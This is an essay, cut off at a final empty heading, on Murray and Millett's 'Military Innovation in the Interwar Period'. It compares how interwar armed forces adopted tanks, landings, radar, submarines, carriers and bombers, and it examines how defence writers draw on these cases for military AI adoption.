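# Murray and Millett's Military Innovation in the Interwar Period as a guide to military AI adoption

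## What is the book, and what did it find about tanks, landings and radar?

*Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* is a collection of essays on how the major powers prepared for war between 1919 and 1939. Williamson Murray and Allan Millett, military historians at Ohio State University, edited it, and Cambridge University Press published it in 1996. The essays cover tanks, aircraft carriers, bombers, radar and landings on defended beaches, all of which existed only in rough form when the First World War ended and shaped much of the Second. Several countries had access to each, but some armed forces used them far better than others. Soldiers still read the book for that contrast. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists it as mandatory reading for lieutenant colonels and warrant officers class one. People who write about how armed forces should adopt artificial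 intelligence often turn to the same period, although most take their cases from other works.

### The study and its sponsor

Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, recalls that Andrew Marshall, the director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, asked for the project in the early 1990s. His small staff compared American military strength with that of rivals over the long run, and in the 1980s it had sponsored Murray and Millett's study of how well armed forces performed from 1914 to 1945. Murray's two lectures, which he gave to American officers, restate many of the book's cases, citing its chapters as sources.

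Marshall explained his interest in the period in a foreword to Krepinevich's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002), which published an assessment his office had issued in 1992. Soviet theorists had been writing since the 1970s that warfare was entering a period of major change, and Marshall's staff came to agree. The staff used the 1920s and 1930s to gauge how large such a change could be. Marshall also thought that American military institutions were still fairly close to those of the interwar years, so what had worked then might work again. The foreword concerns the assessment and does not mention Murray and Millett's book, but both came out of the same office at about the same time, so it seems fair to assume that he had the same motive for the book.

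By May 1994, two years before the book appeared, Marshall had written in a memo that the countries which did well in the first years of the war were those that had worked out how they meant to fight, changed their organisations and trained accordingly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011) reprints the memo. Marshall sponsored the work and already held this conclusion, which is a reason to treat the results with some care. But the historians had been at work for a while by then, and he may well have got the lesson from them.

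Seven of the book's ten chapters are case studies: tanks, amphibious landings, strategic bombing, close air support, aircraft carriers, submarines and radar. Each compares three countries. Britain, France and Germany all had the tank in 1918 but had very different armies by 1940, so the tank alone cannot explain the difference. Three countries per case is still a small sample, and they differed in geography, money and enemies as well as in how they ran their armies. The last three chapters generalise. Murray's *Innovation* (1996) discusses the future of Western forces after the Soviet collapse, when they had less money and no clear opponent. Barry Watts and Murray, in *Military innovation in peacetime* (1996), ask how long it took to turn a vague idea of a better way to fight into something that worked in combat, and whether it makes sense to separate the contribution of individuals from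 that of their organisations.

Innovation here means a lasting change in how an armed force fights. It usually involves new equipment, new methods and a new organisation together, so an army that only buys tanks has not yet innovated. Doctrine is a force's agreed account of how it will fight, which it teaches its officers. Combined arms means using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses.

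### Tanks

Tanks had been used with success only a few times by November 1918. Murray's opening chapter, *Armored warfare* (1996), describes a slow vehicle that broke down often, gave its crew hardly any view out, and had one job, crossing the killing zone between the trench lines. J. F. C. Fuller, a British staff officer, had drawn up a bolder plan for 1919, in which tanks would attack German headquarters and paralyse the enemy's command, but the war ended before anyone could try it. Britain therefore entered the peace with the most ambitious ideas about tanks, though no army had yet tested such ideas in battle.

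The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men. General Hans von Seeckt, who rebuilt the army, therefore had to cut its officer corps from nearly 20,000 to 5,000, by Murray's figures. Other European armies spread such cuts across the different groups in their officer corps, but Seeckt favoured the General Staff, planners who had passed a demanding intellectual selection, even over decorated combat veterans.

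At about the same time, Seeckt set up 57 committees to study the war that Germany had just lost. Murray (1996), in *Joint Force Quarterly*, dates this to 1920. The committees were to write short studies of what situations had come up that nobody had considered before the war, how well prewar ideas had dealt with them, what guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons, and which problems raised by the war still had no solution. Murray counts only one other major effort of this kind, by the American headquarters in France.

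The answers soon influenced practice. In January 1922 Seeckt circulated a report on an exercise with motor vehicles in the Harz mountains, four years before the first comparable British experiment, according to Murray. In his covering letter, Seeckt approved of the exercise, admitted that much about the tactical use of the vehicles remained unclear, and told all staffs to use the report for lectures and study. He explained that the subject was of interest because mobility could make up for Germany's military weakness. Until 1932 the army used cars covered in plywood to represent tanks and motorcycles to represent aircraft.

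In 1932 two senior generals, Werner von Fritsch and Ludwig Beck, rewrote the army's main doctrine manual, *Die Truppenführung*. It covered the whole army, and the use of tanks had to fit within it. Fritsch and Beck described a mobile battle in which commanders on the spot make many of the decisions, and they left room for armour and close air support as both matured. Murray calls it the finest combat manual ever written. Its practical benefit was that officers from other branches already understood most of what a tank commander had to do. Erwin Rommel, for example, was an infantryman until the end of 1939 and led a panzer (armoured) division through France the following May.

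Heinz Guderian, a fairly junior major when he took charge of armoured warfare on the General Staff in 1926, met disbelief. After one trial, Gerd von Rundstedt, a future field marshal, told him it was all nonsense. But Guderian's proposals fitted what German officers already believed about mobile war, and the General Staff let junior officers speak their minds without wrecking their careers. Commanders could also admit failure. After the army occupied Austria without a fight in March 1938, reports on its performance grew more critical at each higher level of command.

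Panzer divisions made up less than 10 per cent of the German force in 1940. Most of the rest were what defence writers now call legacy forces, the existing units that a new capability joins. Murray gives them much of the credit for the victory over France. Old-style infantry divisions in the north kept the French command's attention on Belgium. Farther south, rifle regiments with artillery support crossed the river Meuse and opened the way for the tanks. French and British officers believed that they had met something revolutionary, but few German officers thought so, because they had watched it develop over two decades.

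Murray's admiration for the German army is limited by its officers' contempt for logistics and intelligence, and by its failure to study its strategic mistakes in the First World War, most of which it later repeated. He also warns that historians who work backwards from the breakthrough on the Meuse easily pick out the decisions that led there but tend to miss the arguments and accidents along the way. The warning applies to his own account too, which draws a very tidy line from 57 committees to the fall of France.

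The British case suggests that a leader's vision is not enough. Lord Milne, the head of the British Army in the late 1920s, believed in tanks more than Seeckt did. He spent scarce money on armoured manoeuvres and told his senior officers that only greater mobility could make generalship possible again. In 1928 Seeckt was still cautioning his officers that motorised soldiers would not entirely replace horsemen. But Milne had taken over an army that had barely studied its experience of the First World War, and he began such a study only in his last year in the post. His successor, Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, suppressed the resulting report because it was critical, and he and other unimaginative chiefs undid most of what Milne had started. Fuller eventually broke with the army, partly because it disliked intellectual soldiers and partly because of his own sharp temper.

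The armour chapter illustrates attitudes lower in the army with a 1938 letter from Percy Hobart, another tank pioneer, who was trying to form a mechanised division in Egypt. He told his wife that his cavalry officers were charming but played polo three days a week and had little energy left for anything else. One exasperated man's letter is limited evidence about a whole army, though the suppressed report supports the same impression. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo has since argued nearly the opposite, that innovation itself left the British army worse prepared.

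France shows that taking military education seriously is not enough. Its War College studied the battles of 1918 closely, but only those that supported the "methodical battle", a tightly controlled form of attack that the army had adopted after its disastrous offensives of 1914, 1915 and 1917. In 1936 or 1937, General Maurice Gamelin, who commanded the army at the end of the period, ordered officers to get the High Command's approval before publishing any article or book. One officer remembered that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". Murray dates the order to 1936 in the text of his lecture and 1937 on the slide, and in his article writes only that Gamelin shut off debate in the late 1930s. The methodical battle was already established doctrine by then, so the order could only have protected it.

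### Landings

Tanks had won some victories, but most of the world's armed forces believed that modern weapons had made landings on defended beaches impossible. They took as proof Gallipoli, the failed British-led attempt in 1915 to seize a Turkish peninsula from the sea. As late as November 1938, Admiral Andrew Cunningham reported that the British Admiralty could not picture any particular landing and so would not spend much on equipment to train for one.

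The US Marine Corps had reasons to study landings more closely. It needed a mission to survive as an organisation, and the US Navy's plans for a war with Japan supplied one, which was to seize islands for use as bases. Chester Nimitz, later the commander of the Pacific fleet, wrote in a 1923 student thesis that an American fleet crossing the Pacific would have to refuel at sea or seize bases on the way. At the Marine Corps Schools in Quantico, Virginia, officers studied what might have gone differently at Gallipoli, which Murray believes nobody else in the world was doing. Landings took up 25 per cent of the curriculum there in the mid-1920s and 60 per cent a decade later, according to figures Murray takes from Millett's chapter on the subject.

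The Marine Corps produced its written landing doctrine, the *Tentative Manual for Landing Operations*, in 1934. To write it, the Corps stopped classes at Quantico for five months and put the officers to work on the text. Murray dates the closure to 1931, but that year is doubtful because five months of work would then have finished the manual about two years early. A closure in the winter of 1933 to 1934 would fit much better.

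Practice at sea also started late, because the Marines spent much of the 1920s policing the Caribbean. After they withdrew in the early 1930s and became the Fleet Marine Force, they and the navy ran a series of landing exercises and tried nearly everything their equipment allowed. They landed by day and by night, behind smoke, in concentrated assaults and in scattered infiltration, with different kinds of naval and air support and with feints to draw the defenders away. The planners concluded that a force would need local superiority in the air, at sea and on the ground to get ashore, and that guile would not be enough. Murray judges that by 1940 only large resources were missing.

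Murray's lectures leave Japan almost entirely out of the history of amphibious landings. Millett's chapter, *Assault from the sea* (1996), ranks the Japanese Army as the world's foremost amphibious force in 1921. In 1939 Japan alone had the doctrine, tactical ideas and forces for landings, although Britain and the United States had by then also seen the need. So the US Marines were not alone in foreseeing that need, although an American account presents them that way. In 1939 they had a tested method but still lacked the ships, craft and men to carry it out.

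The method also spread poorly between services. Murray complains that when US Army commanders in Europe planned the landing at Omaha Beach in Normandy, they ignored the Marines' experience of heavy casualties at the Pacific island of Tarawa.

### Radar

For thirty years, nobody wanted the basic discovery behind radar. Alan Beyerchen's chapter, *From radio to radar* (1996), begins in 1904 with Christian Hülsmeyer, a young German whose "telemobiloscope" picked up radio waves reflected from ships up to five kilometres away. Shipping companies came to the demonstrations and admired the device, but bought none. Money was short, wireless telegraphy already met much of the need, and nobody was sure how the patent was affected by the Marconi company's monopoly. Beyerchen regards tight budgets and tolerable substitutes as nearly permanent conditions, so in his view the variable is whether laymen can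 imagine what a new device is for.

*The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes a 1934 air exercise in which Royal Air Force (RAF) fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft. A British government committee then calculated that the fighters needed sixteen minutes' warning of a bomber flying at 250 miles an hour, which meant detecting it about seventy miles from the coast, too far away for observers to see or hear it.

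In January 1935 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard. An inquiry about a "death ray" reached the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt, whose colleague Arnold Wilkins helped show that the ray was impractical. But Wilkins remembered a report by Post Office engineers that passing aircraft disturbed their signals, which suggested that radio could detect aircraft. Hugh Dowding, who then ran RAF research, refused to release £10,000 for the idea until he had seen it work. Watson-Watt demonstrated it to him in February 1935. (Cortes gives 1934, which cannot be right because the committee did not yet exist.) Parliament paid for the first five coastal stations that December, and twenty were ready by September 1939, at a total cost of £10 million.

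To stop a bomber that radar has detected, people have to combine the reports from many stations into one picture, decide which raid matters most, and direct fighters towards it by radio. The RAF began to practise this at Biggin Hill airfield in 1936, before it had a working prototype station, and Tizard and other scientists were there to compare procedures. Tizard, a former pilot, worked out a quick rule that told ground controllers which course would bring the fighters to their target soonest. By the end of the year the RAF expected to intercept 90 per cent of daylight raids, provided that the attackers kept to a constant height. Real attackers would not do that, but the improvement on two in five was still large, and most of it came from better procedures.

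Murray credits Dowding with creating Britain's radar-based air defence system, while Cortes traces its main concepts to Tizard's committee. Neither man started from nothing. Murray notes that the air defence network Britain put together in 1918 lacked only radar and helped to end the German bombing that year. Murray says Dowding took over Fighter Command, the force that used the system, in 1937. But *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, an article in The Strategy Bridge by the US Air Force officer Michael Trimble, dates the new command under Dowding to July 1936. That would give Dowding four years before the Battle of Britain instead of three. The extra year slightly helps Murray's case, because he treats Dowding's short tenure as an exception to his rule that successful innovators stay in one post for a long time.

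The system also needed fighters, but the RAF's leaders mostly wanted bombers, and ministers overruled them. Thomas Inskip, who became minister for the coordination of defence in March 1936, bought more fighters than the air force had requested. He reasoned that Britain had to survive a knock-out blow in the first weeks and could then wear Germany down through its command of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper and easier to build, as The Strategy Bridge points out. It is hard to tell from Murray how much the price influenced the government, because his footnote on the motive seems to have lost some words in printing. He is clear that the decision went largely against the RAF's advice. It is the only case here in which people outside a service predicted the future more accurately than the service did.

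Germany had radar as well as Britain, and Goebel (2024), in *The Battle Of The Beams*, rates some of it above the Allied equipment of the time. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* is therefore too generous to Britain when it asserts that no other nation recognised the possibilities of radar between the wars. The Germans lacked the rest of an air defence system, however, and according to Murray they never grasped that the British had one, which would explain why they bombed the coastal stations only in the early days of the Battle of Britain. They built a true air defence system of their own only after four devastating raids on Hamburg in July 1943.

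The German air force had prepared for short campaigns on the Continent alongside an advancing army. It expected to do the attacking, so it had less reason to work out how to defend against air attack. That is a better explanation than a failure of imagination, which Beyerchen's opening might suggest. The British had been afraid of bombers since 1917, and that fear probably explains part of what accounts of British radar credit to foresight.

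### Submarines

German U-boats came close to cutting Britain's sea routes in 1917, but the navies on both sides then planned as if this had not happened. Holger Herwig partly excuses them in his chapter, *Innovation ignored* (1996), because navies have always found it hard to fit submarines into an existing fleet and give them a definite mission. Murray is more critical in his article. The German navy dismissed the U-boat as a major weapon and relied on battleships, and in 1936 its senior admirals showed no interest when Karl Dönitz pressed for a boat with a higher underwater speed. The Royal Navy, which had defeated the U-boats in the First World War and now had sonar, gave up on anti-submarine warfare. Japan had the best torpedo of the war but never used it against American supply lines, and did so little to protect its own shipping that American submarines destroyed its merchant fleet.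 Individual officers had not forgotten 1917. In the winter of 1938 to 1939, according to the Naval Submarine League, Dönitz took U-boats into the Atlantic to rehearse group attacks on convoys.

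## Why did some armed forces use new technology well and others badly?

The navies that neglected the submarine after 1918 did much more with the aircraft carrier. Britain, the United States and Japan all built carriers between the wars. Hone and Mandeles (1987) note in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies* that all three had to fit new technology into their fleets while money was short and arms treaties limited building, yet they ended up with very different forces. According to Murray, by the early 1930s the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* held over five times as many aircraft as British carriers. His explanation of good and bad innovation relies heavily on how American officers achieved this capacity.

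### Carriers in the US Navy

Much of the early work was done without ships, in war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. In these simulated battles, players made decisions for opposing sides under set rules. Admiral William Sims, who had commanded American naval forces in European waters during the war, came home to run the college and used the games to give officers practice in command. Harris Lanning, who headed the tactics department, recalled that a group of his cleverest students told him there were better methods and that they intended to find them. He supported their efforts. Players could use aircraft almost as they liked, as long as the planes did nothing that naval aviators thought impossible. According to van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), the faculty kept the rules realistic by writing regularly to aviators and to the navy's new Bureau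 of Aeronautics.

The players noticed that air strikes work differently from gunfire. Battleships fire in a steady stream, shifting to the next target when one sinks, while a carrier's aircraft attack in a pulse. The carrier launches what it can, the attack ends quickly, and the carrier can't strike again until the planes have returned, refuelled and rearmed. So a carrier's power depends on how many aircraft it can launch at once.

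A rough example shows why this matters. The numbers are invented, except for 14 and 48, which are Murray's figures for how many aircraft the first American carrier, USS *Langley*, could operate before and after a year of improvements. Suppose ten battleships need five minutes to disable one enemy battleship. If two fleets of ten meet and one opens fire five minutes before the other, the other still has nine ships to fire back, so firing first gives only a fairly small advantage. Now suppose two fleets have two carriers each, 24 attacking aircraft can disable one carrier, and a disabled carrier can't launch aircraft.

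| Aircraft per carrier (first to strike / other side) | Size of first strike | Enemy carriers disabled | Aircraft in the reply | First striker's carriers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 14 | 28 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| 48 / 48 | 96 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 / 48 | 28 | 1 | 48 | 2 |

With large air groups on both sides, the fleet that strikes first wins outright. In the last row, the fleet with small air groups strikes first but still loses both its carriers. These calculations leave out defending fighters, attacks that miss and strikes that pass each other in the air.

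In a war game at the end of 1923, the Blue (American) fleet sent 200 aircraft against the Red fleet and damaged its carriers and one battleship. The college concluded that a fleet should concentrate its aircraft, attack the enemy's carriers first and have a proper plan for its own air defence. Murray notes that the navy did not yet have an operational carrier. Elsewhere in the lectures he overstates this, writing that it had no carrier at all. The *Langley*, a converted coal ship, had entered service as an experimental carrier in 1922.

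Joseph Reeves took the Newport course in 1923, then ran the tactics department and supervised its games. In 1925 he took command of the *Langley* and set out to get more aircraft into the air. His crew worked out how best to use cables to stop landing planes, invented crash barriers, began to park aircraft on the flight deck, and cut the time needed to refuel and rearm. Within a year, the ship went from 14 aircraft to 48 by Murray's figures, or from 12 to at least 42 by those in Mayer's *Incubate Innovation* (2019). The increase came despite safety objections from some aviators. In a 1928 exercise the *Langley* launched 35 aircraft in seven minutes.

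The navy tested such ideas at sea in its yearly fleet exercises, the Fleet Problems. In Fleet Problem IX, in early 1929, the *Saratoga* left the main fleet, slipped past the defenders and launched 83 planes in a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. Murray leaves out that the umpires ruled the *Saratoga* sunk several times after the launch. At the review afterwards, the commander of the attacking force predicted that the navy would come to accept Reeves's plan for a powerful, mobile force with the carrier at its centre. Umpires often came from the Newport faculty and went back to it, so the results influenced the next war games there, and those games influenced the next exercises.

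Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, is more sceptical about how much the navy had learned by 1941. The official reports on Fleet Problem IX and on a mock carrier attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932 focused on operational shortcomings and contained few strategic conclusions. As late as 1939, Admiral Ernest King, an advocate of naval aviation, warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Van Tol adds that there is no record that Newport war-gamed operations with larger numbers of carriers in the 1930s, which he finds puzzling because Reeves commanded the whole fleet mid-decade.

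Some of the caution was reasonable. In the 1920s naval aircraft could not carry bombs that would sink a warship, and a torpedo attack on a ship with anti-aircraft guns was nearly suicidal. Peacetime work produced ships, aviators and a habit of testing, but the navy learned much of how to fight with carriers only in combat. It lost the carriers *Wasp* and *Hornet* in the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942, when its carriers still fought singly or in loose pairs, and it issued a common doctrine for the Pacific Fleet in mid-1943. By early 1944, according to Jones, its planners had moved from the pulse to a continuous flow of aircraft over the target.

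Murray and van Tol agree on most of what happened in peacetime, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely on research by Thomas Hone, Norman Friedman and Mark Mandeles that began as a study for Marshall's office.

### Carriers in Britain and Japan

Britain started ahead in carrier aviation, and in 1917 it sent the United States the design of its first purpose-built carrier. The next year, the British government merged the army's and navy's air services into the Royal Air Force, which then controlled naval aircraft. The officers who had experimented with carrier strikes moved to the RAF, where, van Tol writes, success required belief in strategic bombing, meaning attacks on an enemy's industry and cities. The navy therefore lost the people who might have done for it what Reeves did for the US Navy. The RAF also opposed larger air groups on carriers, since every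 aircraft it bought for the navy left less money for bombers.

The early lead also became a handicap. Britain had built its carriers before anyone knew what sustained flying from a ship required, and it could not afford to replace them. Their limits influenced the design of its aircraft, which in turn influenced its ideas about how to use them. After their experience in the war, naval officers wanted aircraft to find the enemy fleet and correct the battleships' fire. That was a sensible use, and they had little reason to look for another. Some differences from the American ships were reasonable. Britain gave its later carriers armoured flight decks because it expected them to fight in the Mediterranean, within reach of land-based aircraft.

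Japan kept naval aviation inside the navy and in 1927 gave it its own department, which controlled equipment and training. In December 1941 the navy sent 350 aircraft from six carriers against Pearl Harbor. But Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, finds a weakness in its recruitment. About 90 per cent of Japanese naval aviators were non-commissioned officers, who could not rise to senior posts, while over 70 per cent of American naval pilots were officers. Tsukamoto traces this partly to the Japanese navy's commitment to promote graduates of its academy as far as captain, which made a large officer corps hard to sustain.

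Few Japanese aviators gained influence over policy, and officers from surface ships commanded the carriers. Japan began the war with roughly 600 carrier pilots who averaged 800 flying hours, the best-trained in the world. But it had fewer than 3,500 naval pilots in all, compared with 8,000 in the US Navy and Marine Corps. When Japan lost pilots faster than expected, too few experienced ones were available to teach replacements.

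Till's *Adopting the aircraft carrier* (1996), a chapter in Murray and Millett's book, draws a less flattering comparison of the British, American and Japanese navies than Murray does. Till argues that all three underestimated air power at sea, the Japanese least and the British most, but that they differed only in degree. That ranking for 1939 did not predict which navy would do best by 1944, when the ability to replace losses and correct mistakes mattered more than a good start.

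### Murray's four factors

Murray explains the record with four factors: context, institutional framework, leadership and culture.

By context he means mainly whether a force is preparing for a particular enemy. The German army prepared to fight Poland and France, the US Navy and Marines prepared for Japan, and RAF Fighter Command prepared for the German air force. All of them innovated more coherently than forces that planned against an unspecified enemy. *The Interwar Navy's Lessons in Preparing for Great Power Conflict* (Russell, 2021) shows how much Japan's location determined what the US Navy needed. The American fleet would have to cross more than 5,000 nautical miles with few islands on the way. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States had also agreed to stop fortifying Guam and the Philippines, so the fleet could not count on strong bases when it arrived and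 had good reason to take its own aircraft. The treaty signed there also limited battleships, and the navy converted two unfinished battle cruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

Van Tol's evidence makes the enemy look less specific. American officers knew so little about Japanese carriers that their games usually gave Japan's aircraft the same characteristics as their own. He also thinks technical rivalry with Britain drove much of the early work. American war plans used Orange for Japan and Red for Britain, so the Red fleet in the 1923 game was probably British. Still, Japan gave the Americans a definite place to fight and a definite distance to cover, and that may have been enough.

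The institutional framework covers money, careers, outside support and ties to the rest of the force. Admiral William Moffett, the first head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, built the best example. He had won the backing of leading Republicans before taking the post in 1921, and he cultivated Congress and the press. The Bureau controlled its own funds and could pay for better engines and arresting gear without fighting for each item every year. In 1925 the Morrow Board, a presidential panel on aviation, recommended that only aviators command carriers, and Congress made this law. A young pilot could now hope for high command, and ambitious older officers had a reason to learn about flying. William Halsey, later a famous carrier commander, went to flight school to qualify. Reeves took a course for aviation observers that the navy had created for senior officers.

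Moffett was careful not to threaten the battleship admirals. When he testified to Congress in 1928, he stressed how aircraft could help the existing fleet and mentioned carrier raids only as a secondary use. Some historians think he was hiding his real aim. Either way, his approach fits Murray's observation that successful innovators kept a working relationship with their own service, as Guderian did in Germany and Fuller did not in Britain.

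Murray argues that senior officers have to push change from the top, listen to juniors and stay long enough to see the work through. Moffett ran the Bureau for twelve years, until he died in an airship crash in 1933. Several more senior officers had tried to remove him, but his friends in Congress helped to keep him there. Long tenure let him protect people like Reeves, but it would equally have helped a stubborn officer pursue a bad idea. Officers with good ideas also needed an organisation behind them. Henry Mustin, who ran the navy's flight school, was already describing carriers as a means of attack in 1915–17, but the navy had no bureau or programme of games to develop the idea. *Military innovation in peacetime* raises the question of whether individuals can be separated from their organisations, and these cases suggest that they mostly cannot.

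Murray thinks culture matters most, by which he means how seriously officers study their profession and how honestly they judge their own exercises. In the US Navy, a teaching post at Newport helped an officer's career, and Raymond Spruance, who commanded at Midway, served there twice before the war. Moffett accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training to find out what the aircraft could do. The German army's staff college rejected over 95 per cent of those who sat its entrance examination, and nearly half of those admitted failed the course. The Italian general Ubaldo Soddu, by contrast, spent his evenings in the autumn of 1940 composing film music while his front in Albania collapsed.

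Culture is also the hardest of the four to test, because historians already know which armies won when they judge which ones assessed themselves honestly, and most large organisations have some lazy officers and some frank reports. Murray concedes that too many American officers went through the motions in peacetime.

### Strategic bombing

The bomber forces are Murray's main contrast. Officers at the US Air Corps Tactical School developed a theory that bombers flying high in daylight could hit selected factories accurately enough to wreck an enemy's "industrial web". They assumed that the enemy would have no serious air defence and would not adapt. With no particular country in mind, they used the American economy as their model, but the German economy turned out to have different weak points. Most of them also dismissed the First World War as irrelevant. RAF Bomber Command planned in a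 similar way. Both air forces put so much into strategic bombing that in the early years of the Second World War neither could properly carry out reconnaissance, support ground troops or attack supply lines.

American airmen watched others fight for nearly three years before they joined the air war over Europe. The Battle of Britain showed that bombers needed control of the air first, and that finding a target, hitting it and assessing the damage were all difficult. But Murray writes that American bombing doctrine had become dogma by 1940, and the airmen judged that these lessons did not apply to them. In August 1943 they sent bombers deep into Germany to attack Schweinfurt, a centre of ball-bearing production, and lost 60 B-17s in the day's operations. They went back in October and lost 60 more. In Murray's account, their leaders accepted what kind of war they were fighting only after these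 losses.

How well a force could test its ideas in peacetime may matter more than whether it had a specific enemy. Fighter Command and Bomber Command belonged to the same air force and faced the same Germany in the late 1930s, so the lack of a specific enemy does not fully explain their different results. Fighter Command could count how many raiders its pilots intercepted, and Reeves could count how many aircraft left the deck, but nobody could test whether bombing would make an enemy's economy collapse. Murray partly makes this point when he calls the airmen's theories largely unprovable before combat.

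Strategic bombing also shows that a force can innovate without succeeding. The bomber forces had innovated in their equipment, methods and organisation. Kuo (2021) proposes a theory of harmful innovation and tests it by comparing British and German armour between the wars and in the North African desert. If he is right, an account of military innovation needs to explain why some innovations do harm, as well as what helps forces to innovate.

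### Schools that did not help

In his account of culture, Murray emphasizes professional military education, the schools and war colleges where serving officers study war. But it did not save the French army, whose High Command dictated what the War College taught. French officers learned the official method thoroughly, which made it harder to abandon.

The Air Corps Tactical School is a more awkward case because it looks much like Newport. The Air Corps sent many of its future wartime leaders to teach there, and they were free to develop bold ideas. But they had no exercises like the Fleet Problems that could have shown their main idea to be wrong.

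The rest of the US Army also had a good school, the Infantry School at Fort Benning, Georgia, where George Marshall, later the army's wartime chief, encouraged officers to disagree regardless of rank. During his five years there, 150 future generals attended and 50 more served on the staff. But the army promoted officers without regard to talent and scattered its units across the country in tiny garrisons, and it could not gather them for major exercises until war had begun in Europe. It had to learn combined arms in battle, with heavy losses. Schooling seems to have helped where officers could challenge what they were taught and then test alternatives in realistic exercises, as naval officers could at Newport and with the fleet.

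### Posen and Rosen

Two political scientists offer simpler explanations, which Tsukamoto sets out and tests on the case of Japan. Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), argues that armed forces seldom innovate when left alone. Like other bureaucracies, they try to avoid uncertainty, their hierarchies stop ideas from travelling upwards, and their senior officers earned their rank by mastering the old methods. They therefore change mainly after a large failure or when civilians with authority step in.

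Stephen Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991), thinks armed forces can change themselves. Senior officers have to develop a new theory of victory, an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They turn it into concrete, measurable tasks and create a path to high rank for younger officers who do the new work. The change takes about as long as those officers take to reach high rank.

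Posen explains British air defence better, because ministers overruled the RAF on fighters and a new career path can't account for that. His point about failure also fits the German army after 1918. Tsukamoto reports that Posen credits Hitler with prompting Germany's armoured doctrine too. This is less convincing, because Fritsch and Beck rewrote the army's manual in 1932, before Hitler came to power. Civilian intervention can also do harm. Civilians decided to put naval aircraft under the RAF, which held back British carriers for two decades.

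Rosen's theory explains carriers better than Posen's. Moffett's career path for aviators is one of Rosen's main examples, although Congress had to make the rule on command binding, which partly supports Posen. Japan is a clearer test of the two theories. Its civilian politicians had no say in naval promotions, and the armed services could bring down a cabinet, yet its navy still built a first-rate carrier force. Few of its pilots were officers, so few aviators could rise, which also fits Rosen's theory. Tsukamoto sides with Rosen for these reasons, though Rosen sat on the committee that examined Tsukamoto's dissertation.

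Rosen's theory is weaker as a way to distinguish good new ideas from bad ones. The bomber advocates had a theory of victory, and in Britain they had a whole service where they could win promotion. Of the things on Rosen's list, they most clearly lacked a realistic way to measure performance.

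## How do defence writers apply these lessons to AI?

Few defence writers who discuss AI cite Murray and Millett. One exception is Dahlen (2025), who blogs about defence investment and summarises the book as showing that armed forces fail because they lack imagination, integration and courage, not technology. This explanation fits the tank cases, but in 1939 the US Marines still lacked landing craft despite having imagination and a tested method.

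Most of the other writers draw the same cases from elsewhere, often from work linked to Andrew Marshall, who sponsored Murray and Millett's book. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (Sweeney, 2025) takes its interwar examples mainly from a later book by Krepinevich, who wrote the 1992 assessment for Marshall's office. Its endnotes do not list Murray and Millett. Owen Daniels, who uses aircraft carriers as an example in his argument, was the Andrew W. Marshall fellow at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET notes that his argument builds on work he did for the foundation named after Marshall. Neither his articles on AI nor *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare* (Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo, 2023) mention Murray and Millett's book. Some of these writers are therefore repeating one school of thought when they agree that organisation matters more than equipment.

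### Carriers

Daniels made the most direct argument from carriers to AI in August 2023, in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*. He draws three lessons from the US Navy: experiment against a specific opponent, win over the bureaucracy, and give power to people who understand the technology. He adds that luck played a part, since nothing guaranteed that the navy would have someone like Moffett.

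Daniels writes that American planners had identified Japan as their main Pacific rival as early as 1905, which gave the navy a definite problem to work on. He wants the Pentagon to treat China the same way and to test AI under conditions as realistic as it can manage. He warns that a war game that assumes the AI will perform consistently is an unreliable guide to what it can do in battle. But he overstates how much the navy knew when he writes that its experiments used data on Japanese capabilities. Van Tol found that it knew little about Japan's carriers. The navy's firmest knowledge was of distances and bases. For AI, that suggests starting with what planners can know about a likely theatre, such as how far supplies must travel and how often radio links will fail, before guessing at the quality of Chinese software.

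*Back to the Futures* (Simmons, Raisch and colleagues, 2024), a student project at the US Army War College, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the interwar navy spent its limited money well because it had correctly predicted its opponent. American policy has since moved away from planning around one opponent. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy puts the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and no longer calls China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself.

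Daniels's model for dealing with bureaucracy is Moffett, who used experimental results to persuade senior admirals. Daniels doubts that enough defence leaders understand AI to fill the admirals' role, and he lists frequent job rotations among the obstacles. When he wrote, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sat at the policy level, while the army, navy and air force would have to build most of the tools. The Pentagon has since moved that office under its research office. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that the move will suggest to the forces that AI is not ready and will add administrative delay, though officials have promised otherwise. Moffett's bureau, by contrast, had its own money and a direct part in buying aircraft.

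Daniels concedes that differences between AI and carriers limit the comparison. A carrier is a single piece of equipment belonging to one service, and everyone could see that it had displaced the battleship. AI is a collection of techniques for tasks such as navigation, image recognition and data analysis. It is spread across every service, and a tool that works in one setting may fail in another. Private companies also lead its development, and military purchasing struggles to keep up with them. He therefore expects any revolution to come from AI combined with something else, such as autonomous vehicles or cyber operations.

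In a December 2022 Lawfare article, he had explained how to recognise such a revolution. He looks for new ways of operating and organising as well as new technology, and he found that AI had changed little by that standard in either the United States or China. His example of organisational change is misleading, though, because he describes blitzkrieg as separating tank units from soldiers on foot, when panzer divisions had their own infantry and artillery. Readers might conclude from his account that militaries should build separate AI units, but the German experience suggests putting AI into mixed units.

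### Long tenures and new careers

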